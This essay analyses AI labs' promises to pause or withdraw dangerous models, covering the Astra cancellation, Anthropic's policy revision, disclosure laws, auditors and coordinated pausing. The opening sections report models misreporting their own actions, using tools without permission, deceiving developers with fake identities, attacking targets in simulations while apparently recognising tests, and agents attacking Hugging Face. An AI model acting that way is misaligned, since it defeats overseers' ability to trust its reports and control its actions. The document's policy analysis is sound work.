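On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI researchers testing it found that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

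These faults are worse together, because a user who can't trust an agent's report may never learn that it exceeded its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

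News outlets described the decision differently. NPR's headline called it a delay, and CBS News was similarly restrained in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gangwar (2026) put the model's faults in the headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Both descriptions were partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

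Most experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of a model, but not of how the company made it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached its decision. Jackson thought OpenAI had decided correctly but that no private company should be making such decisions.

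Senator Chris Van Hollen took the same view in a statement that lamplighter (2026) reposted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*. He welcomed the cancellation but said without mandatory standards the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, and was still waiting for answers.

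The timing of the cancellation was awkward for OpenAI because its annual developer conference was the next day and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. GPT-6 Astra had already been public for more than three weeks, and withdrawing a model that people use is much harder than cancelling an unreleased one, as OpenAI had learned from users' attachment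 to GPT-4o.

OpenAI now has to show that later versions no longer have the faults. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause, so the company would also need evidence from other tests.

### Safety or publicity

Public stops used to be rare. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted more time for safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The delay lasted less than four weeks. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, Axios wrote that it might be the first time a leading lab had held back its own model over cyber risks. By the end of September, OpenAI had also announced two training pauses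 and the cancellation, and Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own.

That is a real change, but most of these stops followed incidents that had already drawn attention to the companies. Stopping will be normal when labs also report stops that no outsider would have noticed, including unnecessary ones.

Some people suspect that labs announce stops to make their products look powerful. Jackson expected this charge and replied that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The details of this case mostly support him. A company seeking good publicity would do better to call its model too capable to release than to admit that the model misled users about its own actions. OpenAI also gave up a launch only days or weeks away.

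The timing partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI made the announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when showing caution could be useful. It also had a flagship model less than a month old, so it lost less by cancelling the next one. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI stopped for safety reasons and was glad to be seen doing so. Publishing the test results would help settle the question.

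A company that gets some credit for stopping is more likely to forgive the employee who asks for the next stop. The press doesn't always give that credit. In August, when OpenAI paused some work and Anthropic did not, Axios ran the headline "OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff", as though OpenAI had lost its nerve. Companies can also be praised for merely talking about slowing down. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

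### When reluctance is useful

Reluctance does prevent some needless stops. Anaesthetists who hesitated to use the needle technique were avoiding a procedure that often failed, and a go-around can put an aircraft in danger. If anyone at a lab could withdraw a model without hesitation, withdrawals made out of nervousness would harm the hospitals and companies that depend on it. The government order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 would probably have done less harm if the officials had been more hesitant.

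Some people hesitate because they doubt the evidence, so they check the logs or ask a colleague. A lab should allow this kind of hesitation but put a time limit on it. Fear for one's job or standing is a much worse way to screen out false alarms, because it depends on the caller's rank, the vice-president's mood and how close the launch is, none of which affects whether the danger is real. As a result, a confident senior engineer with a weak case is more likely to stop the model than a new employee with a strong one.

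The lab can replace that fear with requirements that increase with the size of the response. Pausing one research job should need no justification, while a full withdrawal might require staff to write down their evidence for a second person to check. If needless stops become too common, the lab can tighten the trigger for everyone. If it instead punishes someone for calling a needless stop, people will call fewer stops, including necessary ones.

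Protection should cover only stops called in good faith, because an employee could call one to sabotage a rival team's launch. A reviewer can ask what evidence the person had and whether they reported it honestly, but should not penalize them for being wrong.

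## Whether labs keep promises to stop

A lab can protect an employee who calls a needless stop, but nobody protects the lab from losing customers or falling behind rivals while its model is offline or its training is halted. An escalation ladder works only if the lab still follows it under that pressure.

A lab gives up almost nothing by promising to stop while no model is near the danger threshold, and the promise immediately earns goodwill from recruits and regulators. The lab has to make a sacrifice only later, when it has a valuable model and a reason to stop it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a person or company gains by making a promise and later gains by breaking it.

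### A game between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each discover a dangerous skill in the model they are training. Each can halt training or continue. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in invented units.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two labs, A and B, both do better if both halt than if both continue. But if B halts, A's payoff is 4 if it continues and 3 if it halts. If B continues, A's payoff is 2 if it continues and 0 if it halts. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do, and B continues for the same reason. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used to describe the labs' position in the summer of 2026.

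A promise changes the outcome only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a lab that promised to halt loses 1.5 units in fines, lawsuits or lost trust if it continues. If B halts, A now gets 2.5 by continuing, so it prefers to halt. If B continues, A gets 0.5 by continuing and still nothing by halting, so it breaks its promise. A penalty of more than 2 units would make A halt whatever B does. A penalty between 1 and 2 makes both labs halt only if each trusts the other to do so.

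The table describes some stops much better than others. When a lab's own model is at fault, that lab bears much of the harm from continuing, through lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, even though Anthropic was not broadly slowing down. Rolling back a bad update for a day also gives a rival little advantage. The commitment problem is worst for a long halt over a skill that other companies' models will soon have too.

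### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

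Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule, but the rule did affect its decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of safeguards, so it launched the model with them. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves among the company's own staff. The change may have been realistic, since such people are very hard to defend against, but it meant that Anthropic met a deadline partly by lowering the standard just beforehand.

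On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

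This is the case in the table where A halts and B continues, with the added claim that the public also loses when the more careful lab falls behind. The claim is plausible but hard to test. A company could also use it to justify continuing in almost any situation, because it can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of its own safety goals, and rules for regular risk reports and outside review of them. Its firmest commitment to stopping is now a narrower promise in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, which is when a delay would harm it least.

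Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The versions in force from October 2024 did contain such a warning. Karnofsky conceded that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, which the post called "binding ourselves to the mast".

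In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, one person recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. Thezvi also asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not.

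Both sides can be right about the facts, since the text allowed revision while employees led people to expect something firmer. Anthropic also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the rule. But if a company can rewrite its promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, the promise is only a statement of its current intentions. Anyone who joined the company or opposed regulation because of the pause commitment was relying on something Anthropic could withdraw.

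### Exceptions for what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

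These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's general power to revise its policy, and the public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see when OpenAI uses the exception. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every lab adopts a similar clause, one careless release could let a second company relax its rules a little, and a third could then cite the second. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

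In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety policies across the industry.

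The index used evidence gathered up to June 3, so the finding covers what the companies had written before the summer's incidents. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training, even though its written promise had been weakened. But the pause followed an embarrassing breach, so it may not show how the company would respond to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

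The institute also examined the companies' new support for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made a pause conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others could verify, and none promised to go first. The proposals did not settle what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, which are the main things an escalation ladder has to specify.

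### Scoring the published policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The promise to publish is easy for anyone to check. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy. The other eight had not, although publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model.

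In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored those twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy, so it applies to a version that still contained the pause commitment.

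The companies scored low partly because they were measured against industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. To see what was already feasible, the researchers gave a hypothetical policy the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. It scored 54% overall, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. The hypothetical policy scored 75% there and the median company 20%, yet a company could copy most governance arrangements from a rival or a bank without new research.

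The researchers found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, a lab can approve a model and decide afterwards that the risk was tolerable.

The study acknowledges its limits. Scoring involves judgement, and the criteria measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. A company may also do more or less than it has written down. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how likely Anthropic is to stop when it should.

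The Future of Life Institute's index also covers areas beyond the policies, such as testing, whistleblowing and current harms. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got the lowest grade, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Graders with other views might well have given higher marks, but the weakened pledges are easier to verify than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

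Neither assessment can show that a lab has no plan for an emergency. Companies keep much of their incident planning private, partly because an attacker could exploit a detailed account of how staff respond. An outsider who finds no rollback procedure can't tell whether the company lacks one or keeps it confidential. A confidential plan may work in an emergency, but it can't serve as a public promise, because nobody outside can check whether the company followed it. An independent assessor could help by reading the plan, watching a drill and publicly confirming the result without releasing the details.

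### Disclosure laws and their side effect

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
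|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The company publishes it and must follow it | The company publishes it and must follow it | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Duty to stop | Only what the company's own plan requires | Only what the company's own plan requires | The company must hold back, restrict or withdraw a model whose risk it judges unacceptable |
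| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two state laws mainly require companies to tell the public and the authorities what they are doing. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. SB 53 addresses one weakness that SaferAI found, which is that companies could weaken a commitment without giving a reason. A company that materially changes its plan must now publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

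SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

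The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could probably have argued that California did not require a report. A rule that covers only disasters gives regulators little chance to learn from the near misses that come first. Hospitals and airlines have found that near misses are much more common than accidents, and therefore more useful for spotting a pattern early.

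Making companies follow their published plans also discourages them from publishing precise ones. Suppose one lab promises to roll a model back within two hours of a confirmed trigger, and another promises to take "appropriate measures in a timely manner". If a rollback takes three hours, the first lab has broken its plan and may owe a fine, while the second has a good defence. A lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would naturally recommend the vaguer wording, even if the engineers were working to the two-hour limit.

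California's fine is small for a large lab, but a violation could also damage the lab's reputation and help private plaintiffs. A company about to sell shares has another reason to word its commitments cautiously, because American courts are more willing to hold it to a specific statement than to a general expression of good intentions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is not yet clear exactly what would violate SB 53, and that uncertainty also encourages cautious wording.

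There is no direct evidence that lawyers caused the vague wording in current policies. Much of it predates these laws, and companies also have a technical reason to be vague, since they don't know which tests will matter for future models. But the laws do give companies an incentive to be vague, which legislators could reduce by prescribing what every plan must contain. If each company had to state a deadline for responding to a serious alert and name the position that can order a rollback, vagueness would itself be a violation. A regulator could also treat a slightly late rollback leniently when the company reports it promptly, so that companies aren't discouraged from setting ambitious deadlines.

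### Outside assessors

An outside assessor makes a broken promise easier to detect, which makes breaking it riskier for the lab. At present, assessors mostly test models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that even this is difficult, because several testers often share one usage-capped connection to a model and they run out of time before the launch.

To check whether a lab keeps its promise to stop, an assessor needs access to the log of alerts, the times when staff responded and the reasons they gave for continuing. Testing the model would not have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue on June 27.

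The assessor also needs to be independent of the lab. In a critique of a White House accord on AI, Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair because an auditor that a lab selects and pays may hesitate to report a broken promise, though stricter rules for assessors could also bring established firms like Schellman more business. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

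Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because most brokerage firms must belong to it to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them. A testing body that AI companies could ignore or leave would have much less influence. So far, outside assessors have given the public better information, but labs still decide whether to stop.

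### Contracts with customers

A lab could write its ladder into its customer contracts. If a trigger fired and the lab kept the faulty version running past the deadline, customers could claim compensation for the resulting damage. *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions contractual liability as one way to enforce a binding commitment to test models for dangerous skills.

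Contracts are best suited to rollbacks and withdrawals of tools, because customers suffer directly when an agent deletes their files. They are poorly suited to training halts, because a customer has no stake in stopping an unreleased model and may be eager for its release. The victims of a dangerous model may also have no contract with the lab that would cover the harm. Customers usually bargain for uninterrupted service, so the first useful step is to add an exception for safety stops, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. A promise to stop could later be added to the same contract.

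### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's main proposal is for rival developers to pause together. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous skills. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, and withholds their release and any related research. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. Everyone then contains the dangerous model, investigates why it failed and adds protections. Each developer resumes only when its models meet agreed safety thresholds.

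They describe four versions, which differ in what happens to a company that carries on.

| Version | Why a developer would pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure |
| Agreement between developers | The developers have promised one another |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor requires it |
| Law | The state can punish a refusal |

The two middle versions show how the scheme could change the game between labs A and B. If both labs have signed the same contract and a shared auditor tells them that a model has failed, each has more reason to expect the other to halt. The moderate penalty of 1.5 units, which was too weak when B continued, is then enough to make both keep the agreement.

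Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar. A lab would have a strong incentive to argue that its own model was different. The scheme might also discourage thorough testing, since a developer that finds a dangerous skill stops its own work as well as everyone else's. Mandatory tests by the shared auditor would reduce this risk. The proposal also requires developers not to publish the weights of frontier models.

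Competition law is a further obstacle. Rival companies that agree to hold back products may be acting like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor or other third party could notify the developers, which might avoid some of the legal problems because the companies would not deal with one another directly. A government could remove more of the risk by exempting pauses that meet published conditions.

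Many experts and lab employees support pausing in principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. More than 1,200 lab employees signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition for a joint slowdown, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing a petition, like making a promise years ahead, requires little sacrifice. The same Axios report that described the prisoner's dilemma tied about 40% of the American stock market to the AI boom and noted fears that a slowdown would let China take the lead.

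No group of labs has yet paused under such a scheme. The closest case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, find similar incidents and pause some of its tests and training. The two companies had no agreement to do this, and Anthropic acted because it found the same fault in its own work. Labs could make such warnings and checks routine by promising to notify one another of serious incidents within a day and to check their own systems within a week. Sharing a warning doesn't commit anyone to hold back a product, so it should raise fewer legal problems than a joint pause, and a lab loses little by keeping the promise even if its rivals break theirs.
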